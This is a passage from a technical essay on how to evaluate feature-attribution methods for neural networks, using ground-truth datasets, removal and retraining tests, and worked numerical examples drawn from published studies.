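Accuracy and the overall distribution of scores can both stay the same when an evaluator resamples a feature that the network uses. In the earlier classifier that computes x₁ + 0.5x₃, where x₃ is noise between −1 and 1, resampling x₃ leaves the accuracy at 100%. It also leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, because the new values of x₃ come from the same distribution as the old ones. Yet an individual input's score can change by up to 1, which the evaluator would notice only by comparing each input's score before and after resampling. For the *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds of Domeniconi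 and colleagues, the networks' high accuracy likewise doesn't show how much the background changes the scores.

Resampling features one at a time can miss features that the network uses redundantly. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among three identical features. Changing any one of them never changes the vote, so the evaluator would conclude that the network uses none of the three. Resampling two or three together would show that it does use them. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features, so evaluators have to choose which groups to test.

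An evaluator also has to think of a feature before testing for it. One who tested only houses and cycles would never have discovered that networks were counting edges. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that controlled synthetic data make it possible to intervene on features without creating artefacts. This helps make the test realistic, but the evaluator still has to work out which features to try.

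The third step is to repeat the whole check on networks trained from different random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed alone can change which shortcut a network learns. Similarly, Fontanesi and colleagues found that the rule a two-layer GIN network seemed to follow on BA2Motif varied with the size of its learned weights. The code for Faber and colleagues' paper repeats each experiment ten times by default. Ten repeats are useful but can miss a fairly common failure. If all ten networks use the intended feature, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Repeats estimate how a training procedure tends to behave, so an evaluator still needs to run the first two steps on the network whose attributions they are scoring.

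## When an attribution scores badly, is the explanation or the network at fault?

When an evaluator doesn't know which features a network uses, a low attribution score is hard to interpret. The attribution method may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly described a network that learned something other than the designed features. Akhavan Rahnama calls this uncertainty the blame problem.

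One published dataset contains four clusters of points, and its designers chose at random which features matter in each cluster. Their ground truth gives the horizontal feature no importance for the top-left cluster. But the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates points by that feature, so a faithful attribution would credit the feature and score worse for it.

### A faithful attribution that loses

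Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the designed features and x₃ is a shortcut that usually agrees with x₂. A network relies equally on x₁ and x₃ and not at all on x₂, so a faithful method returns (0.5, 0, 0.5). Its mass accuracy, the share of credit that falls on the designed features, is 0.5. A second method scores 1 by returning (0.5, 0.5, 0) regardless of the network, perhaps because its inventor tuned it on similar data.

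With a network that did learn the designed features, the scores are the other way round:

| Network relies equally on | Attribution | Faithful? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | No | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Yes | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | No | 1 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore come from an unfaithful explanation of a good network or a faithful explanation of a bad one. A score of 1 is just as ambiguous. Other unfaithful attributions of the shortcut network would score anywhere from 0, for (0, 0, 1), to 1.

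Switching to rank accuracy or cosine similarity wouldn't help determine whether the explanation or the network is at fault. All of these metrics compare the attribution only with the answer key, so the same attribution gets the same score whichever network it describes.

Averaging over many networks does not help either. If 80% of them learned the designed features and the rest use x₁ and x₃, the faithful method averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, while the method that ignores the network still averages 1. Testing more networks only makes the wrong conclusion, that the faithful method is worse, look more certain. With 100 networks, the standard error of the faithful method's average is about 0.02, so the 0.1 difference would be significant by any ordinary test.

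An evaluator could correct for this by measuring r, the average share of the networks' reliance that falls outside the designed features. A perfectly faithful method averages 1 − r, which is 0.9 here. Any other average, higher or lower, proves that the method made mistakes, so this check would show that the method that scored 1 was wrong. But measuring r requires checking what each network uses and having a rule for dividing reliance among features, and attribution methods differ in the rule they use.

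### Retraining a network to change its heat maps

It can also be unclear whether the explanation or the network is at fault when people supply the ground truth, because people and networks may use different information to solve a task. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps for chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had outlined. They found that the maps located disease poorly and concluded that doctors could not rely on such methods. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, reply that such a comparison "primarily evaluates the quality of the models".

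They trained a convolutional network to detect 14 conditions and then trained it further on 668 X-rays with radiologists' outlines. They rewarded one version for Grad-CAM maps that fell inside the outlines and another for maps that fell outside. They also trained both versions to keep predicting the conditions correctly. The table gives their results for two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened area around the heart). AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The hit rate is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the outline.

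| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Trained towards outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Trained away from outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Trained towards outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Trained away from outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

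For the second condition, Grad-CAM's hit rate was nearly the best possible on one network and the worst possible on another with the same AUC. The hit rate therefore depends on the network as well as on Grad-CAM. Even the original network's scores differed from those of Saporta and colleagues, which Baniecki and colleagues say may be due to differences in implementation.

It is less clear that the networks had started to use different parts of the X-ray. The extra training acted directly on the heat maps, so a network could have learned to produce a different map while using the same evidence as before. Earlier researchers had manipulated heat maps this way on purpose. If that happened here, Grad-CAM is at fault for maps that don't follow the evidence. Altering the X-rays and checking whether the predictions changed could have settled the matter, but the experiment didn't include this step,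 so we can't tell whether the networks or Grad-CAM were at fault. The experiment supports the view that the score reflects the combination of network and method, which Baniecki and colleagues call a "model–explanation pipeline", but it doesn't show that the score mostly measures the network.

They then tested three network designs with four other methods, starting either from random weights or from weights learned on other medical images. They again trained one version of each combination towards the outlines and another away from them. In 20 of the 23 combinations with a reported result, the two versions differed by less than 0.1 in mass accuracy. The largest difference was 0.174, between networks with AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723. These methods' scores were apparently harder to change than Grad-CAM's hit rate, at least with this training procedure, which worked badly for one of the four methods.

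Baniecki and colleagues conclude that starting from medical images makes the scores harder to manipulate, but their evidence is mixed. The effect was clear for rank accuracy and statistically indistinguishable from zero for mass accuracy. They also trained each network with only one random seed.

### The same predictions with different scores

Two networks can give identical predictions for every input and still get different attribution scores. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts these scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network scores class A as x₁ and class B as −x₁, and a second network adds 3x₃ to both scores. The difference stays the same, so the two networks give the same probabilities and have the same accuracy and loss.

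For an input with x₁ = x₃ = 1, multiplying weights by values for class A gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₃ an attribution of 0 in the first network. In the second, x₁ gets 1 and x₃ gets 3. If x₁ is the only designed feature, the mass accuracy falls from 1 to 0.25. Both attributions are correct, because the second network's score for class A depends on x₃. An evaluator could avoid the problem by explaining the difference between the two class scores, which is 2x₁ in both networks.

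Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built such a pair from a real image classifier by changing only its last layer. They showed both versions a grid of photographs from different classes and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain the score for one class, bighorn sheep. LRP passes a score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. In one version, 65.7% of the positive credit fell on the photograph of the sheep, compared with only 11.9% in the other.

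They constructed that pair by hand, but ordinary training choices can have large effects too. Gairola and colleagues froze pre-trained image networks and trained only a new final layer, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy stays the same when every class's score shifts by the same amount, whereas binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each class. For a network pre-trained with DINO, a technique for learning from unlabelled images, LRP scored 52% on the grid test with cross-entropy and 92% with binary cross-entropy. For one pre-trained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, the scores were 19% and 51%.

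Such changes barely show up in accuracy. On three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the two losses gave accuracies within 1.2 percentage points of each other, while localisation improved by as much as 15.7 points.

Gairola and colleagues describe the higher scores as better explanations. But LRP's rules hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the network, whose class scores had become more specific to their classes. Grad-CAM didn't improve consistently on conventional networks, so an evaluator comparing it with LRP could reach a different verdict depending on how the final layer was trained.

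### Brain scans with artificial lesions

Many evaluators would expect a more accurate network to rely more on the designed features, and so to get higher attribution scores. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation between accuracy and attribution score. The study added three to five artificial lesions to each image in a set of brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions in each image were all round or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. The lesions' pixels were the ground truth, and attributions were scored by rank accuracy.

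They started with two versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. One was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other to tell men's brain scans from women's. They then retrained each version on the lesions at five depths, from only the earliest layers to the whole network. Attribution scores generally rose as they retrained more layers, though for some methods the scores levelled off or dipped along the way.

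Oliveira and colleagues suggest that a more accurate network is likely to focus better on the relevant features. That is plausible, but a correlation can't show how much of the rise in attribution scores came from the networks using the lesions more and how much came from the attribution methods being more accurate for more deeply retrained networks.

The ground truth may also include more lesions than the network needs. Every lesion in an image has the same type, so recognising one is enough to classify the image. In the example shown, the heat maps generally missed some lesions. If the network used only the highlighted lesions, the maps were faithful but still scored lower. In that case, neither the network nor the attribution method was at fault, since the network classified the image correctly and the method showed which lesions it used.

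### Keeping only correct predictions

Evaluators often drop the inputs that a network gets wrong, as Amiri and colleagues did with their tables. This removes the cases where relying on the wrong features produced a wrong answer, but keeps those where it happened to produce the right one. If the network has a good shortcut, nearly all the cases where it relies on the wrong features will remain.

In the example where 20% of the networks use the shortcut, suppose those networks are 90% accurate and the others 99%. Dropping the errors reduces the shortcut networks' share of the test from 20% to 18.5%. The faithful method's average rises from 0.9 to 0.907, still well below the score of 1 for the method that ignores the network.

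Oliveira and colleagues applied a strict version of this defence by scoring only the 2,371 test images that all their networks had classified correctly. The attribution scores still depended on what the network was first trained on and how much of it they had retrained. When they retrained only the earlier layers, all the methods scored lower on networks first trained on everyday photographs. Scores also varied widely between images, even for networks with high overall accuracy.

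Filtering out incorrect predictions also has a drawback. People often want an explanation because a model has made a mistake, and the filtered evaluation can't show whether a method works in those cases.

### Keeping only accurate networks

A minimum accuracy is a better filter when the shortcut lowers accuracy. In the same example, requiring 95% accuracy would exclude every shortcut network, and the faithful method's average score would be 1. But if x₃ always agreed with x₂, both kinds of network would be equally accurate and the filter would exclude neither.

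An accuracy filter removes networks that predict poorly, but it often misses a case that *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, in which the data allow several rationales and the network has learned only one of them, or a different one altogether.

Attribution scores can differ even among accurate networks. When Oliveira and colleagues repeated their analysis with networks of similar accuracy, every attribution method scored higher on the networks pretrained on brain scans. Before this matching, the networks pretrained on everyday photographs had been the more accurate group. Gairola and colleagues' two classifiers made identical predictions, so no filter based on accuracy or loss could separate them.

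Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attribution scores depended on the network's design even among their most accurate graph networks. One design, Graph Nets, gave highly variable scores with every attribution method. It keeps a summary of the whole graph alongside the information about each node, and the researchers suggest that this may mix up information that an attribution needs to assign to individual nodes. On some tasks, regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, also changed attribution scores independently of predictive performance. Given these effects and the decline in scores late in training, a low score can still have several causes even when the network meets a minimum accuracy.

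### Comparing methods on one network

Running every attribution method on the same network removes differences between networks, so if one method scores 0.9 and another 0.5, the network can't be the whole reason for the gap. But it can still affect which method scores higher. On the shortcut network in the example, the faithful method scores 0.5 and the method that ignores the network scores 1. Errors in an answer key don't cancel out when methods are compared, because they lower the faithful method's score more.

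The result may also not apply to other networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers using the same 1,000 photographs. They recorded how often each method's heat map peaked inside a box around the object, and ranked the methods separately for each classifier. The average correlation between two classifiers' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.17 between a standard convolutional network and one of the newest transformers.

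Grad-CAM's rank changed the most. Its highest point landed in the box for 98% of images with the convolutional network, ResNet-50, but for only 55% with the transformer, EfficientViT-B2, which is below the 61% expected from a randomly chosen point. Because the classifiers also differ in size, and the published results come from a single random seed, the experiment can't isolate the effect of design.

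Here, comparing attribution methods on one network helps show whether the explanation or the network is at fault. On EfficientViT-B2, integrated gradients hit the box for 90% of images and occlusion for 88%. Since occlusion records the network's own responses, its result suggests the network responds to the object. Nishankar and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM can fail on the smaller EfficientViT or its sibling even though the network still has a usable grid of final features. They blame the network's form of attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image and so breaks the link between a cell in Grad-CAM's grid and the same place in the photograph.

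Results also depend on the choice of score. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of credit inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B, another transformer, fell from perfect to 0.51. On EfficientViT-B2 it scored 0.27, compared with 0.57 for a method based on how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. The evidence against Grad-CAM on that network therefore doesn't depend on scoring with the more lenient box.

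### Changing the network on purpose

An evaluator can also damage the network and see whether the attributions change. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that on graph networks with random, untrained weights, attributions scored no better than chance. A method that always returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) would fail this control, because it would score 1 even on an untrained network.

They also trained networks on data with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. They called an attribution method faithful if its score fell with the network's accuracy. CAM did best overall, while on one task the score for the gradient multiplied by the input showed little relationship to accuracy. The test would catch a method that ignores the network, since its score would never fall. But it assumes that a network's use of the designed features declines in step with its accuracy, which is the low-error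 assumption in another form. A network could keep using the right part of a molecule while its predictions became less reliable, and a faithful method would then do badly on the test.

In another experiment, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried to control what the networks learned. A molecule's label depended on whether it contained a group of atoms, P. They made a second group, Q, accompany P more and more often in the training data. The networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising molecules with both groups. They expected a faithful attribution to highlight both P and Q, and CAM and integrated gradients consistently did well.

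The test molecules contained both groups, P alone or neither. On these, a network that used only Q would behave like one that needed both groups, accepting molecules with both and rejecting those with P alone. A faithful attribution for the network that used only Q would highlight only Q and lose points for leaving out P. Testing the networks on molecules with Q alone would have distinguished the two cases, because only a network that needed both groups would reject them.

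## Can the network's response to removed features serve as ground truth?

Evaluators who have no list of designed features often use the network itself as the reference. They remove part of the input, run the network again, and treat the change in output as that part's true importance. The network doesn't need to be accurate for this to work. If it relies on a timestamp, erasing the timestamp will change its output, and an attribution that credits the timestamp will score well.

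However, the change in output also depends on what replaces the removed feature and on which other features are missing.

### Three removal scores

Evaluators commonly use three scores:

- **Deletion:** The evaluator removes features one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. The output should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
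- **Insertion:** The evaluator starts with a blank input and restores the features in the same order. The output should rise early, so a larger area is better.
- **Sensitivity-N:** The evaluator removes N features at random and notes both the fall in output and the sum of those features' attributions. After many random draws, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the two, then repeats the procedure for other values of N.

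Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, every feature equals 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The output is 6, and the obvious attribution is (3, 2, 1). Deleting features from highest attribution to lowest reduces the output to 3, then 1, then 0. The reverse order scores worse because the output falls more slowly, to 5, then 3, then 0. Insertion raises the output to 3, 5 and 6 in the correct order, and to 1, 3 and 6 in reverse. The correlation in Sensitivity-N is perfect for (3, 2, 1), because removing any set of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their attributions.

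Attributions can get a perfect score and still be wrong. Suppose the correct attributions for three features are (3, 2, 1). Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so (100, 2, 1) scores just as well. Adding the same amount to every attribution doesn't affect the correlation in Sensitivity-N, so (2, 1, 0) also gets a perfect score there, even though it gives no credit to a feature that the network uses.

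### Features that can replace each other

Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is present, and 0 otherwise. Both are present in the input. If the evaluator removes x₁ first, the output stays at 1, so x₁ looks useless. Removing x₂ as well changes the output to 0, so x₂ seems responsible for the whole output. An evaluator who removed x₂ first would conclude the opposite. If the evaluator inserts features instead, the first one inserted seems responsible for the whole output and the second looks useless.

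Adding a third feature makes the scores contradict each other. Let the network compute

4·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃

with all three features equal to 1, so that the output is 5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 between x₁ and x₂ and returns (2, 2, 1). Another attribution, (4, 0, 1), gives all of it to x₁.

| Attribution | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 5, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 5 |
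| (4, 0, 1) | 5, 4, 0 | 4, 5, 5 |

Deletion favours (2, 2, 1) and insertion favours (4, 0, 1). Sensitivity-N doesn't resolve this disagreement. When the evaluator removes one feature at a time, only x₃ makes a difference, so the correlation for (2, 2, 1) is −1. When the evaluator removes two at a time, it is +1. These contradictions arise even though we know exactly what this network computes.

Removing features in larger groups can hide their importance too. Zhang and colleagues built a network that counts the white pixels in an image and returns the remainder after dividing by 30. If an evaluator blacks out 30 white pixels at once, the output stays the same, even though each one affected the count. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to change the standard scores and compare outputs after removing each single pixel.

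### Inputs the network has never seen

If an evaluator blacks out a tenth of a photograph and the network's confidence falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the black pixels. The network's test accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because the altered photograph falls outside the distribution the test images came from.

This also allows an attribution to score well on removal without explaining anything. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang (2024) optimised the score directly by searching for the removal order that changes the prediction most. The resulting orders scored well but did not reflect how the model behaves on the original input.

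Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much unfamiliar inputs distort removal scores. They used a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew which pixels mattered. Each image had four patches of different colours on a very dark grey background, and the network counted the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. They removed pixels by making them pure black, which is a common choice and looks almost the same as the background. But the network also had channels that responded to any unfamiliar colour, including pure black, and these channels disturbed the counts unpredictably.

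They ranked eight attribution methods by how well each matched the known pixels, and ranked them again by each removal score. These are the correlations they report between the two rankings:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the effect of unseen data | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| With the effect of unseen data | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal scores are unreliable when the network wasn't trained on the altered inputs. That follows from how they built the network, since a black pixel that shouldn't matter can change its output. The size of the effect is much less certain, because with only eight methods, a few changes of rank make a large difference. Their published ranks also give correlations of 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without the effect, and −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with it, which differ from the correlations they report.

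The published comparison may not isolate the effect either. Deletion ranked the eight methods in the same order in both conditions, so its correlation with the reference ranking must have changed because the reference ranking did. The captions support this, because they describe a different set of correct pixels for each condition. An appendix also describes the network "without" the effect as still having the extra channels.

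In the network that counts white pixels, black is the normal background, so removing a pixel still produces a normal image. The three correlations for this network were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. They support removal scores less than they seem to, because the modified scores just count how many of the removed pixels were white, and the white pixels are also the ground truth.

### Retraining after removal

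Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making the altered inputs familiar by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the dataset, including the test images.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels from each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
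4. Measure the new network's accuracy, which should be low if the attributions found the important pixels.

Many popular attribution methods did no better in this test than removing pixels at random.

The retrained network has learned to work with missing pixels, but it is no longer the network the attributions describe. Suppose the label is x₁, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, x₃ is noise, and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful attribution is (1, 0, 0). If the evaluator removes x₁ and retrains, the new network learns to use x₂ instead. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible result, the same as one that credits only the noise.

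Cai and colleagues describe ROAR as testing whether an attribution method identifies all the features relevant to the task. A faithful method can do this only if the network uses all of them, so ROAR depends on that half of the low-error assumption even though it has no answer key.

They also found a problem that doesn't require copies. Suppose water appears in 80 of 100 pictures of boats and 60 of 100 pictures of ducks. Water is evidence for boats, so a faithful attribution gives it a positive score in the boat pictures and a negative score in the duck pictures. An evaluator who removes the highest-scoring features will erase the water from the boat pictures and leave it in the duck pictures. Guessing the class from the water alone would be right 60% of the time before the removal and 80% afterwards, because every picture with water now shows a duck. The retrained network can learn to use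 this cue, and its high accuracy then counts against a faithful attribution.

Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue. They prove that, under mild conditions, removing the highest-scoring features makes the negatively scored ones more informative about the class. Even pixels on the object can correctly receive negative scores. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the score for "duck" and 2 to the score for every other class lowers the probability of "duck".

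### Keeping features instead of removing them

One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their attributions, which would remove the water from both sets of pictures but wouldn't help with copies. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain. Good attributions should then lead to high accuracy. In the example with copies, the evaluator keeps x₁, and the faithful attribution gets a perfect result. But (0, 1, 0) does too, because a new network can learn the label from x₂, which the original network ignored.

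KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computation, avoids this mistake in some cases. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring features but retrains only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the training data. If the earlier layers did not extract x₂, the final layer cannot recover it, and (0, 1, 0) scores badly. If they did extract x₂ and only the original final layer did not use it, the retrained layer could use it, and the wrong attribution would pass. KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than full retraining if it also uses a tenth of the training epochs.

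Cai and colleagues pair KAFT-C with a test that removes the features with the largest attributions, whatever their sign, and again retrains only the final layer. They plot accuracy as the share of removed pixels rises from 10% to 90%, and use the area between the two curves as the overall score, with a larger area being better. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and smoothed integrated gradients adds noise in a similar way.

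| Dataset and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | not tested |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

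On the three smaller datasets, all the methods tested scored worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed. ROAR also ranked integrated gradients first on STL-10 and last on MNIST, whereas the new tests ranked it first on all three datasets.

Cai and colleagues count this as a success because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to win. That is a questionable way to validate a test. Integrated gradients measures each feature against a baseline, and the evaluator replaces removed pixels with the same baseline, so the test suits this method better than its rivals. On Swin-T, a transformer, integrated gradients did little better than random, and Cai and colleagues blamed the method rather than the test. They may be right. In their example, (x₁ − x₂)² with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero although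 changing either would change the output. But if they accept the test because the expected method wins, they can't easily tell whether a surprising result reflects a fault in the method or in the test.

### Data built for clean removal

It's also possible to train the original network on inputs with missing parts from the start. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this in *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines which of 50 classes it belongs to. To remove a wing, the program draws the background that the wing was hiding, so no black patch is left behind. The training data include birds with one or more parts missing, so the network is used to them. The importance of a part is

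output for the whole bird − output for the bird without that part

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 with the wings and 0.3 without them, the wings have an importance of 0.6.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes:** They turned the birds into black-and-white shapes and dropped three classes that differed from others only in colour.
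- **Time series:** They traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of each point from the centre. To remove a wing, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again.
- **Tables:** Each row has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. They measured a feature's importance by lowering it by one step.

Their models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. They argue that the low scores don't matter, because the importance of a part comes from the model's responses, whether or not the model predicts well. This is an advantage over designed features, which can serve as ground truth only when the model's error is low.

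Removing a feature isolates its effect less cleanly in the time series than in the pictures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept the centre fixed so that the distances before and after a removal would be comparable. But removing a wing can change the length of the outline, which shifts all the later points along the series. The model may be responding to this shift as well as to the missing wing.

They tested nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series. RISE estimates importance by hiding random parts of the input, DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, and LORE derives rules from inputs similar to the one it explains. The table gives each method's average similarity to the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means they didn't test that combination.

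| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The silhouette results don't establish which method is best, because the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between images, and another score reverses the order. That score measures how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and guessing would score 0.5. LIME ranked last on similarity but first on this score, with 0.93, while the gradient scored exactly 0.5.

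Both scores also give every pixel of a part the same importance, so a faithful map that highlighted only the wing's edge would score lower on similarity. The *Where's Waldo?* shapes have the same problem.

The gradient scores 0.980 on tabular data almost by definition, because a feature's importance there is the effect of a very small change, and the gradient measures nearly the same thing. Integrated gradients measures each feature's effect relative to a baseline of zero. Suppose the model is 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 0.9). Changing each feature by the same small amount gives importances in the ratio 2 to 1, while integrated gradients returns (0.2, 0.9). After both are scaled to add up to 1, their similarity is only about 0.52, although neither contains an error.

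Rawal and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. They point out that an evaluator can choose how to alter inputs so that a removal score exactly reproduces LIME or SHAP, and whichever method it reproduces will then get a perfect result.

### Does removing one part at a time capture interactions?

Removing one part at a time works if each part contributes separately, but not if parts can replace each other. If a network can recognise a class of bird from either its beak or its wings alone, both get an importance of zero. The clean background doesn't help, because the measurement is accurate and the network doesn't need either part when it has the other.

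Parts that work only together have the opposite problem. If the network needs both the beak and the wings, removing either one takes away the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it and the importances add up to more than the network's output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe both situations for loan applications in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

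FunnyBirds makes a fuller test practical. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list six parts, so an evaluator could run the network on all 64 combinations of present and missing parts for a given bird. The training data already include birds with several parts missing. The 64 outputs would show every interaction between that bird's parts. But an attribution has only six scores, so the evaluator would still have to choose a rule for reducing the 64 outputs to six numbers. One such rule is the Shapley value, and another is to score each part by how much the output changes when only that part is removed.

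This wouldn't work for single pixels. An image with only 100 pixels already has more than 10³⁰ combinations.

### Tests that don't remove features

Rawal and colleagues proposed AXE, a test that uses only real inputs. It selects the few features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs, and finds the rows in the dataset most similar to the input on those features. It then uses the model's predictions for those rows to guess the model's prediction for the input. The attribution scores well if the guess is right. If a bank's model decides by income alone, applicants with similar incomes will get similar decisions, so an attribution that ranks income highest will score better than one that ranks shoe size highest.

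AXE is designed to resist an attack called fairwashing. A dishonest company could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The attributions would then describe the harmless rule, and a removal score that relies on similar inputs could rate them highly. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this manipulation every time.

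AXE can help people distinguish models of similar accuracy only when their predictions differ. It uses only a model's predictions on real data, so if one network uses x₁ and another uses x₂, an exact copy of x₁, any attribution gets the same score for both. Rawal and colleagues accept part of this limitation on principle, since they think an explanation shouldn't depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. But an engineer who wants to know what happens when the x₂ column breaks needs to know how the model treats such inputs.

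A feature can also predict a model's output without affecting it. If a lending model uses only postcodes, and postcodes are closely related to race, an attribution that wrongly names race could do well on AXE. A good AXE score is therefore evidence that the named features predict the model's decisions, but not that the model uses them.

*Do Explanations Explain? Model Knows Best* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach, using the network itself to generate input features that influence its output. An attribution method can then try to identify these features. This gives better evidence that the network responds to a feature than a dataset designer's intentions do. But Zhang and colleagues object that the generated features may be unlike anything in the training data, and that it is unclear which parts of them contribute to the output, and how. An evaluator still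 wouldn't have a correct score for each pixel.

### Which question should an attribution answer?

Removal tests can rate the same attribution differently even when nobody has made a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight tests and divide each into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Some tests require the attributions to match the changes in output. Others require the output to fall when the important features are removed, or to stay high when only those features remain.

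They prove that these requirements can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose an explanation of the earlier network, 4·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃, may name only two features. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output from 5 to 1, while removing x₁ and x₃ lowers it only to 4, so the pair x₁ and x₂ ranks higher on a test of which features the output depends on. But keeping only x₁ and x₂ gives an output of 4, while keeping only x₁ and x₃ gives the full 5, so the pair x₁ and x₃ ranks higher on a test of which features are enough to produce the output.

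Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an attribution can be accurate only if it stands for a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't specify that claim. In their view, researchers should decide what an explanation will be used for and choose a test that fits that use, rather than look for one correct test.

They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of the Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, although neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally,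 giving 2 each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries.

Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it. Removing one factor at a time would put both at the top of the list, which seems better for an applicant looking for errors. But if either problem were enough to add the 4, removing one at a time would assign zero to both, and the notice would leave out the largest cause of the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases.

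## Can data be built so that high accuracy proves which features were used?

It can, if the evaluator makes the original features bad at predicting the label and then plants a better one. Low error often fails to show which features a network uses because several features predict the label about equally well. Zhou and colleagues remove this competition. They start with natural data, such as photographs of two species of bird, and change it in two steps:

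1. They keep each label with probability r and switch it to the other class otherwise.
2. They alter part of each image according to its new label. For example, they add a watermark to every image that now has a positive label and leave the others alone.

### The accuracy limit

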